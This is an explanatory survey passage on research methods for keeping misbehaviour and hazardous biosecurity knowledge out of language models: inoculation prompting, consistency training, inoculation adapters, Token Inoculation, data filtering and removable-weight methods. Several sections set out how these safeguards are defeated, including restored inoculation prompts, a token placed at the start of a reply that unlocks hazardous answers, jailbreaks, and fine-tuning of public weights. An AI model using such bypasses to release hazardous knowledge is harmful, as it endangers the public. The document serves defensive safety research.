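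A model trained with stratified inoculation still misbehaves when somebody restores the inoculation prompt. To weaken the prompt's effect, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under it with clean ones, and the bad behaviour became less common roughly in proportion. They also added a password to the prompt and trained the model to misbehave only when the password was correct. Even the most effective of twelve wrong or altered passwords produced much less bad behaviour than the correct one. A company could delete the password from users' messages, as with a control token, but neither measure would protect a model with public weights.

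### Training the model to ignore the restored prompt

A developer who has no use for the bad behaviour could try to remove it even when the inoculation prompt is present. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used a method that trains a model to respond in the same way to a clean request and to a version containing something that might lead it astray. After inoculation, the inoculation prompt is what leads the model astray.

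They began with an inoculated model and collected its answers to questions with no system prompt. They then restored the inoculation prompt $t$ and trained the model to give the same answers. For a question $q$ and a saved answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid t, q, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

This method uses ordinary next-token training. When the moderation assistant replies civilly without instructions, the developer saves the reply, then trains the assistant to give that same reply even when told to be mean. The model generates the clean examples, so the developer doesn't need another source for them.

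Gautam and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on three kinds of harmful data. Misalignment fell to nearly zero with the inoculation prompt restored and stayed there without it. Paraphrases of the prompt and indirect ways of invoking the same persona also produced less misalignment than before. This matters because the extra training could have suppressed misalignment only for the prompt's exact wording.

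But the test was small. Each measurement used eight questions with five answers each, and a model that gave no bad answers in 40 attempts could still give them around 7 percent of the time. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, ordinary follow-up training on helpful conversations also looked successful on standard questions, until they added a cue from the original data. Consistency training is more promising because the model learns to behave well with the strongest known cue present, but researchers still need to search more widely for cues that the training left out.

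Consistency training also makes the model's default behaviour the standard for its behaviour under other prompts. If an inoculated model is still sycophantic without a system prompt, consistency training will teach it to be sycophantic under the inoculation prompt too. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the method can reinforce misalignment a model already has. A developer should therefore check the saved answers before training on them. A model that ignores requests for abuse also could no longer help write abusive comments for testing a forum's filters, which might be a legitimate reason to keep that ability.

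### Replacing the prompt with temporary weights

Inoculation adapters avoid training under a special prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues introduced them in *Inoculation Adapters*, using LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They first trained one adapter to make the model behave badly. With that adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second on data that contained both wanted and unwanted behaviour, then discarded the first.

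If $W$ is one of the model's original weight matrices and $x$ is its input, the output during the second stage is

$$(W + \Delta_{\text{bad}} + \Delta_{\text{task}})\,x,$$

where training changes only $\Delta_{\text{task}}$. In use, the output is $(W + \Delta_{\text{task}})\,x$. The bad adapter does the job of the inoculation prompt by making the bad behaviour less surprising during training. But the developer removes it before release, so a user has no training prompt to restore.

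The bad adapter doesn't have to be trained on data similar to the second adapter's. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues rewrote answers to 5,000 general questions to be flagrantly misaligned and trained the bad adapter on them. They trained the second adapter on dangerous extreme-sports advice in French. The finished model learned to answer in French and showed less emergent misalignment than a model trained with an inoculation prompt.

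Riché and colleagues then ran three experiments to see whether other prompts could bring back the bad behaviour. These prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. All four kinds brought back bad behaviour in models trained with inoculation prompts. With the basic adapter method, none raised it above the level in the original model or a model trained on safe data. An automated auditor also held 20 conversations with each model to look for harmful responses. The prompts it found did not make the adapter models significantly more misaligned than the original. They call this weak evidence, which is fair given so few conversations.

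Adapters have another advantage for a model trained on abusive threads, because they can work even when the original model refuses to follow an inoculation prompt. In an experiment with a model that refused to write hate speech, adapters suppressed what it later learned, but inoculation prompting did not. Adapters also worked when the unwanted behaviour was a new skill that no prompt could have elicited before training. A model trained on French written in a cipher learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher.

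The bad adapter has to produce the specific unwanted behaviour. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size gave no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some, but it also weakened the wanted behaviour. This may be because the second adapter learned to work only in combination with the first, much as everything a model learns while trained with a fixed prompt can come to depend on that prompt.

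That problem also affects the real method. Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted behaviour best, but it kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Riché and colleagues tried to fix this with gates, which learn when to turn the bad adapter down. The gated versions kept more of the wanted behaviour but let through more unwanted behaviour, though still less than inoculation prompting did. The method's average advantage over other methods is also uncertain, partly because results varied widely between experiments. Three of the nine were designed to be hard for inoculation prompting.

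*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a forum post on the work, lists other limits. Nobody has studied the method in reinforcement learning, where a bad adapter would probably push the model towards bad strategies as it explores. Regular features of the training data could still become cues for the unwanted behaviour. When asked directly, models trained with the method often showed more of that behaviour than a model trained only on safe examples, so a user who asked the moderation assistant for an insult might still get one.

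## Can hazardous knowledge be kept in the model and refused by default?

Developers usually use inoculation to stop a model from learning an unwanted behavior, but sometimes the information a model learns is itself dangerous. The virology that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine could also help someone make a biological weapon. A developer may want to keep such dual-use knowledge in a model without making it available to everyone who asks.

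In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose tying hazardous knowledge to a special token. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains a model to answer hazardous questions after the token and to refuse the same questions without it. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2 to 17.9 percent, while general accuracy fell from 79.7 to 74.2 percent. Training the model only to refuse lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 1.9 percent, but it also lowered general accuracy to 47.9 percent.

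### Measuring and erasing hazardous knowledge

The hazardous questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and experts removed any they considered sensitive. Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested models on them before and after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The scores were similar to those on the public questions, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for the sensitive ones.

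The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78 and 86 percent for four open models. These scores overstate the danger somewhat. *Deep Ignorance* identified 405 questions that three models all answered correctly from the options alone. *Token Buncher* (2025) points out that much of WMDP is harmless specialist knowledge, such as how to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A low score usually means that a model lacks the knowledge, but a model that has the knowledge can also score low by refusing to answer.

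Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford later compared with masking. It fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces useless activations. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for a token $x$ at one layer of the model in training, and $h_0(x)$ the activation at the same layer of the original model. The loss, averaged over tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_{\text{hazardous}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h_0(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert^2.$$

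Here $u$ is a random direction fixed throughout training, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the activations for hazardous text towards an oversized random vector, which later layers process poorly. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text, taken from Wikipedia, close to their original values.

RMU cut the biology accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by only one point. But RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology, and Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it "unlearns too much".

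It is also unclear how thoroughly unlearning erases knowledge. Linear probes recovered almost none of the hazardous information after RMU, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) warns that a model's hidden states can retain information that no longer appears in its output.

### Marking sentences and teaching two responses

Token Inoculation starts from a finished chat model and has five steps:

1. Score each sentence for hazard. Lee and colleagues collected sentences containing laboratory terms such as "plasmid", and others containing clinical terms such as "patient". A separate model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the difference between the two groups' averages gave a direction. A sentence's score measures how closely it aligns with that direction.
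2. Put the token before every sentence that scores above 0.15. This marked 40.5 percent of the sentences in the biology papers that Li, Pan and colleagues had gathered for unlearning.
3. Continue next-token training on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents, with no loss on the token itself.
4. Fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, with the token just before each answer. Mix in 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary examples.
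5. Run the model without the token.

The third step resembles Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, but only hazardous sentences carry a token. Unlike the quarantine token, this token has no documents explaining it. The fourth step adds examples of how to behave without the marker, which plain inoculation prompting lacks.

The hazard score measures wording rather than danger. In a paper about Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, it marked as hazardous a sentence listing the immune cells that control the infection. Lee and colleagues accept that a better score is possible. They also note that different services need different boundaries between hazardous and harmless text, and that changing the boundary currently means marking the text again and retraining the model.

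### Why might knowing the answer make refusals more selective?

Refusal training alone includes hazardous biology questions followed by refusals, but no harmless virology questions followed by answers. A model can therefore fit the training examples by refusing anything that sounds like virology.

Token Inoculation also trains the model to answer the same questions. To predict an answer, the model has to represent what information would answer the question, and Lee and colleagues expect it to base its refusals on that more detailed representation. It should then refuse questions with hazardous answers and help with harmless questions that use the same vocabulary.

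The model's activations just before it responds are consistent with this explanation. Lee and colleagues reduced them to two dimensions and found that 43 percent of MMLU's virology questions fell in the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous questions. In that region, the model with refusal training alone refused virology questions as readily as hazardous ones. Of all 166 virology questions, it refused 97, while the model with Token Inoculation refused 33. Even among the virology questions closest to the hazardous ones, the Token Inoculation model refused only about a third.

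A simpler explanation may be that Token Inoculation gives the model 2,000 biology questions to answer, while refusal training alone gives it none. Adding harmless virology questions to ordinary refusal training might prevent many of the unnecessary refusals, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. When they applied Token Inoculation to computer security, they added nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data because the model was otherwise likely to refuse too much.

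### Working through the combined score

Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in a single score. Safety $S$ is the share of the original model's hazardous accuracy that training removed. Utility $U$ is the share of its accuracy on MMLU's virology questions that remains. For Qwen2.5-14B,

$$S = 1 - \frac{17.9}{79.2} = 0.77, \qquad U = \frac{48.2}{53.6} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{2SU}{S+U} = 0.83.$$

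This kind of average, the harmonic mean, is low if either number is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. The main results, averaged over three training runs, were these:

| Training | Hazardous biology | General accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | n/a |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |
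| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |

DPO and another unlearning method, NPO, did worse than Token Inoculation on both kinds of accuracy. Refusal training alone was very inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in its combined score across the three runs.

The score is unfair to unlearning because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while a guess is right a quarter of the time. A model that had forgotten all the hazardous biology and guessed would have a safety value of 0.68. If its virology knowledge were intact, its combined score would be 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation's. RMU's 22.9 percent is about what guessing would produce, so it is not evidence that RMU left more hazardous knowledge in the model.

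Token Inoculation still scores higher than RMU if any result at or below guessing counts as complete safety. RMU's combined score implies that it kept about two thirds of the original virology accuracy, so on this more generous scale it would score about 0.80, and Token Inoculation would score 0.95. Token Inoculation's advantage is therefore that the model can still answer more harmless virology questions. RMU is no longer the strongest unlearning method. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a newer one that lowered accuracy on hazardous questions further on two small models and kept slightly more general knowledge.

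The virology questions are a poor measure of usefulness. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 of them and found errors in 57, most often a wrong answer in the key. This probably explains why a capable model gets only 53.6 percent. The drop to 48.2 percent is only nine questions out of 166. The model refused many more than that, but a refusal doesn't lower its score if it would have got the question wrong or the key is faulty.

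The general accuracy figure understates the loss in biology because it averages biology, virology and a broad group of subjects outside science and technology. In a separate test with questions in chat format, accuracy on general biology fell from 89.6 to 66.4 percent, and the model refused a fifth of the biology questions. Accuracy on the broad group rose from 79.4 to 89.2 percent. The rise may have come from practice, since the fine-tuning data included about 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science.

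Token Inoculation had the highest combined score in all five models Lee and colleagues tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In Phi-4, its lead over refusal training alone was well within the variation between runs. The abstract reports hazardous accuracy near 18 percent, with 93 percent of general accuracy kept, as if both figures applied to every model, but only Qwen2.5-14B matched both. Hazardous accuracy ranged from 17 to 30 percent across the models, and the smallest Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B each kept only about 78 percent of their general accuracy.

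### What the model writes when there are no options

Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model picks the right option, but a person seeking dangerous information would want an explanation. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the options and had the models write their own answers. One language model graded each answer for correctness, and three checked it for details that could help somebody produce a biological hazard. An answer counted as hazardous if any of the three flagged it.

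| Training | Hazardous questions: correct | Hazardous questions: refused | Hazardous questions: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training alone | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

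This comparison is fairer to unlearning because guessing no longer helps. Token Inoculation again had the highest combined score, 0.87. Refusal training alone and RMU each scored 0.76.

After RMU, the model answered nearly every hazardous question and was usually wrong, but a wrong answer can still contain dangerous detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the judges considered most hazardous, 38.7 percent of the RMU model's answers contained usable detail, compared with 8.5 percent after Token Inoculation and 2.8 percent after refusal training alone. A developer who cares only about withholding dangerous detail would therefore choose refusal training alone.

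Token Inoculation's refusals are only relatively selective, since the model would refuse three in ten of a virology student's questions. The RMU model would refuse none of them but get more of them wrong, which may be worse for a student who can't tell which answers to trust.

The test has two weaknesses. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, and Token Inoculation and RMU differ by about eight correct virology answers. They also retrained the Token Inoculation and refusal models on written answers, but not the RMU model.

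### Does more hazardous knowledge make refusals more precise?

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how much the model learned about the hazardous answers. They set the share of the 2,000 fine-tuning questions that had correct answers at five levels, from 30 to 100 percent, and kept the refusals and the ordinary examples the same. They trained five models at each level and excluded one model whose refusals fell outside limits they had set, which left 24.

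They measured the selectivity of each model's refusals as

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}.$$

A model that refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. In the open-ended test, Token Inoculation scores 0.66 on virology refusals, and refusal training alone scores 0.49.

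Models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the token present were also more selective without it, with a rank correlation of 0.54. When the training answers were several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 models.

This moderately supports the explanation. The 0.54 is the correlation between selectivity and each model's final accuracy, which depends on chance differences in training as well as on the share of correct answers Lee and colleagues set. For the experiment with longer answers, they also report the correlation between selectivity and the share they set, which was weaker, at 0.52. Training on wrong answers might also confuse a model about biology in general and make harmless questions harder to recognise. Even if more knowledge sharpens refusals, a model may not need hazardous knowledge to refuse well enough, since there is evidence that developers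 can align models without it.

Another experiment left the marks out of the biology papers but kept the same fine-tuning. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 36.9 percent, compared with 17.9 percent with the marks. Virology accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.4 percent. The marks evidently made refusals stronger in the 14-billion-parameter model, but they made almost no difference to the combined score in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

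Adding the token before an answer made refusal words less likely in the model's internal predictions, whether or not the papers it was trained on were marked. The token also made words such as "virus" more likely, but only in the model trained on marked papers. Fine-tuning seems to teach the model that the token switches refusals off, while the marked papers connect the token to a subject.

The threshold for marking sentences also matters. With only a quarter of the sentences marked, the model answered more hazardous questions correctly, and with 86 percent marked, it did worse on virology. The best share was about 40 percent for multiple-choice questions and 65 percent for written answers, so a developer would have to search for a suitable threshold.

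Lee and colleagues added the marks only after the model had learned the subject from unmarked text. They have not tested marking from the start of pretraining, which might make the knowledge depend more strongly on the token. That would also require a hazard score that works on the whole corpus, and a score built from laboratory and clinical terms would not work there.

### Who controls the token?

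The method assumes that users reach the model through a company's servers and never control the token. When Lee and colleagues typed the token into hazardous questions, as a user might, the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3 to 88.8 percent, probably because in training the token appeared just before the answer and not inside the question. If the company's software doesn't recognise the token and splits it into ordinary pieces, the refusal rate rises to 97.3 percent, but the model also refuses 77.7 percent of virology questions.

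The token works as intended when it appears at the start of the model's reply. The model then refuses no hazardous questions, answers 80.4 percent of them correctly and gets its original virology score. A service that lets customers write the beginning of a reply would therefore have to block the token there too.

This could help legitimate research. Li, Pan and colleagues suggested giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists, the original one. With Token Inoculation, a company could serve both groups from one set of weights by adding the token for approved accounts. The company would still have to check who those users were and what they wanted.

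Si, Sun and colleagues (*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, 2026) use secret strings in a similar way to switch a model's general behaviour. They had Qwen3-8B write a constructive reply, an unfiltered reply and a refusal to each of about 11,000 prompts, then fine-tuned it to give each kind after a different random string in the system prompt. The unfiltered mode lets a company test its own safeguards. On English tests, the model gave a constructive reply 95.8 percent of the time when that was requested, an unfiltered reply 67.8 percent of the time and a refusal 88.6 percent of the time.

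Si and colleagues did not mark any pretraining text, and their safety examples always included a string. Without a string, the model relies on what it learned earlier. In a version trained on English and Chinese rules, the average safety score in English fell from 97.5 to 94.0 out of 100 when the string was missing. Token Inoculation depends less on earlier training because it trains the model to refuse when the token is missing.

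Users might still find other ways around the refusals. Lee and colleagues report no success rates for ordinary jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) or for prompts that only hint at the token's meaning. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, the English word "quarantine" undid most of the protection that a special token had provided. Explicit refusal training may make Token Inoculation less vulnerable to this, but confirming that would require a similar test.

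A company can also train the model further to refuse jailbreak prompts. After Lee and colleagues did this, the model correctly answered only 1.3 percent of open-ended hazardous questions without the token. With the token, it correctly answered 43.6 percent, about as many as the original model, so the extra training had hidden the knowledge more thoroughly without removing it.

Lee and colleagues do not consider attackers who have the weights, and say that a public model would need additional defences. Anyone who downloaded their model could put the token at the start of each reply and get the hazardous answers without further training.

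## Is it safer to remove harmful text or confine it to separate weights?

A developer who plans to release a model's weights can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of them by deleting the hazardous text before training. The developer can also train on the text but confine most of what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, then delete or withhold those weights. In experiments so far, both approaches have made scientific knowledge harder to recover than unlearning has, usually with a small loss in other abilities. The evidence that they work for abusive text is much weaker.

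### Filtering whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

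The filtered models scored at chance on hazardous biology questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. Filtering was less effective when the models could compare the options, perhaps partly because they could guess from clues such as answer length. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the full biology test. The researchers dropped the questions most open to guessing, but some clues probably remained.

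Anthropic found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing:

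$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33.$$

Even the unfiltered model had learned little of the material, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well filtering would work on a more capable model.

It does show how hard it is to choose a filter. On a set of test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier, slightly ahead of a small fine-tuned model. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents the small model had flagged. The resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions. One possible reason is that the test documents were written by a language model and may not have resembled real web pages closely enough.

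### Filtering single tokens

A page about a hydroponic farm might mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to delete the whole page or leave the sentence in. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a closely related one to keep. They tested two methods:

- Masking leaves medical tokens visible but gives them no loss, as in masked SLUNG.
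- Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

They measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. If a filtered model trained with computation $C$ has loss $L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$ on that text, its slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C'}, \quad \text{where } L_{\text{ordinary}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C).$$

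For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. An ordinary model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both slowdowns grew with model size. They can exaggerate the difference in ability because loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a moderate gap in loss can correspond to a very large gap in computation.

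Other tests confirmed that the models had lost most of their medical ability. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their written answers to common health questions were at least ten times less correct. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other subjects did not noticeably change. Token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability.

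Filtering needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped even a small share of them, filtering became much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold so it flagged more text helped, because large models could still learn most harmless subjects from what remained. But the lower threshold also made the models worse at everything else.

### What fine-tuning can recover

Researchers test whether knowledge is gone by trying to reteach it. They fine-tune the model on text about the missing subject and measure its performance as training continues. If performance recovers after a few examples, the model had probably kept the knowledge but stopped using it. If performance recovers about as slowly as in a model that never saw the subject, the model is probably learning the subject afresh.

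Some studies fix the amount of fine-tuning and compare the scores afterwards. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses accuracy on hazardous questions after retraining to check whether erased knowledge "resurfaces". Other studies set a target and compare how much text each model needs to reach it. Either way, the result applies only to the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack might recover more.

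O'Brien, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a small adapter to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. A company that adapts a public model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but not filtering.

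The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might cost more. They don't know how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering sometimes beats unlearning by a smaller margin. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much medical text to recover as the model treated with the unlearning method RMU. Their headline claim that filtering is ten times as robust applies to token removal. Medicine comes up in many documents about other things, so a document filter probably leaves much of it in. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had a narrower target, and their filter erred toward deleting too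 much.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard to answer unaided but easy with the abstract of a particular paper. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences. The researchers point out that anyone who could find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model's help may not add much.

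They also tried teaching the models falsehoods in place of facts, by adding biology papers rewritten with errors to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often improved the models' scores on hazardous questions. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering out abusive text does not offer the same protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues attacked models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* project, and the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

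### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering fails when the classifier misses harmful text, because the model learns from that text as it would from any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous text, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging text would remove less harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

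Their alternative builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and other colleagues introduced in 2024. For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. Ordinary training then updates all the weights, while gradient routing limits which weights a given text can change.

Shilov and colleagues' version is called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Before training, the developer sets aside a small group of weights, $\theta_D$, to delete later, and keeps the rest, $\theta_K$. For text labelled harmful, the simplest form of the update is

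$$\Delta\theta_D = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_D}\mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \Delta\theta_K = 0,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The model uses all its weights to read the text, but only the deletable ones learn from it. Other text follows different rules:

| Label | Weights in use | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | All | Deletable only |
| Harmless | Kept only | Kept only |
| None | All | All |

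Training on harmless text with the deletable weights switched off teaches the model to work without them. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 4,096 units in another part of the layer. For comparison, a weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

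After deletion, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. On neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. On general subjects, it did slightly worse than an ordinary model, as if 5 or 6 percent of its training computation had been wasted.

They then fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

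| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM was therefore about as hard to reverse as strict filtering. Some of its advantage over the weak filter arose because the SGTM model was slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered at similar rates later in fine-tuning.

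The method suits biology articles better than the forum thread. If a developer labelled the whole thread harmful, both "You are an idiot" and the moderator's note would train only the deletable weights. Deleting those weights could remove much of what the model had learned about recognising insults. Labels on individual tokens might avoid this, but Shilov and colleagues labelled whole documents and did not study abuse.

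### How each method handles labelling mistakes

A model can still store most of what it learns from unlabelled harmful text in the deletable weights. Once labelled examples have made those weights useful for biology, an unlabelled biology article tends to activate them, and training changes them more than the others. Researchers call this absorption. Filtering has no equivalent, because a filter either deletes an article or leaves it for the whole model to learn from.

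To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish text:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}.$$

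In one run, about 144 million tokens of Spanish text, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After the separate weights were deleted, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, a leakage of about 0.7 percent. Filtering has a leakage of 100 percent by definition, because the model trains normally on any text the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but these are tiny models, and Spanish is much easier to tell apart from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary virology.

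Absorption depends on how the developer treats doubtful text. If a classifier confidently labels a hazardous article harmless, SGTM switches off the deletable weights while the model trains on it, so only the kept weights can learn from it. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues limited this risk by labelling only a tenth of the apparently harmless text as harmless and leaving the rest unlabelled. A developer should therefore reserve the harmless label for text that is very likely to be safe.

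### Separate modules for separate subjects

A company may want to give virologists one version of a model and security researchers another. With filtering, it would have to train a new model for each combination of subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with a removable module for each subject, a method they call GRAM.

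Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes the activations at each token separately. GRAM adds smaller blocks beside it. With a shared block $E_1$ and modules $E_2, \dots, E_N$, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where the company sets $m_i$ to 1 to switch a module on and to 0 to switch it off. Users can't change these settings by typing anything, so there is no token for them to discover. A company that releases the weights can delete the modules first.

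During training, text about virology always updates the virology module. In the main experiment, it also updated the shared weights about half the time. Updating the shared weights helps the model learn virology well when the module is on, but leaves some of that knowledge in weights the company will keep.

Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. They compared five versions of it, one with every module off and four with a single module on, with separately filtered models. GRAM came close to matching the filtered models on general text, on subjects meant to be kept and on subjects meant to be removed. Training the filtered models took five times as much computation. GRAM also worked with several modules on at once, so four modules could provide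 16 versions. LoRA adapters trained for each subject did about as well alone but generally interfered with one another when combined.

The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half the labels and scored each model by the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss on the removed subjects, so a lower score means better removal. GRAM scored 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM did better because it kept every module active on unlabelled text, which allowed absorption to occur. The experiment did not test wrong labels. If virology text were mislabelled as general, GRAM would usually train on it with the virology module switched off.

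Even GRAM's 0.60 is far from complete removal. The model predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through training. That is less than a twofold slowdown, compared with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold, although the figures are not directly comparable because Rathi and Radford had labels for all their text and used a different subject and different baselines. Much of the ability of Roland and colleagues' models to predict a virology paper probably came from general English and other scientific papers.

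Their fine-tuning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens for each removed subject. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method called MaxEnt. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones recovered less of the removed knowledge. Part of this trend is expected, because the researchers used the same amount of fine-tuning text for every model, which was a smaller share of the larger models' training data. They ran each setting only once at the two largest sizes.

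They also did not test what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. That training could reinforce the separation or spread knowledge out of the modules, so the developer would need to repeat the fine-tuning tests on the finished assistant before publishing its weights.

A company that filters out harmful text may still be able to offer that knowledge to approved users. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could train the missing text back into a filtered model and offer that version only to people it trusts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a restricted database, since the model can use information it reads. The database would keep the hazardous details out of the weights, but it may not replace the deeper familiarity with a subject that comes from pretraining.

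### Does a model have to know hazardous material to refuse it well?

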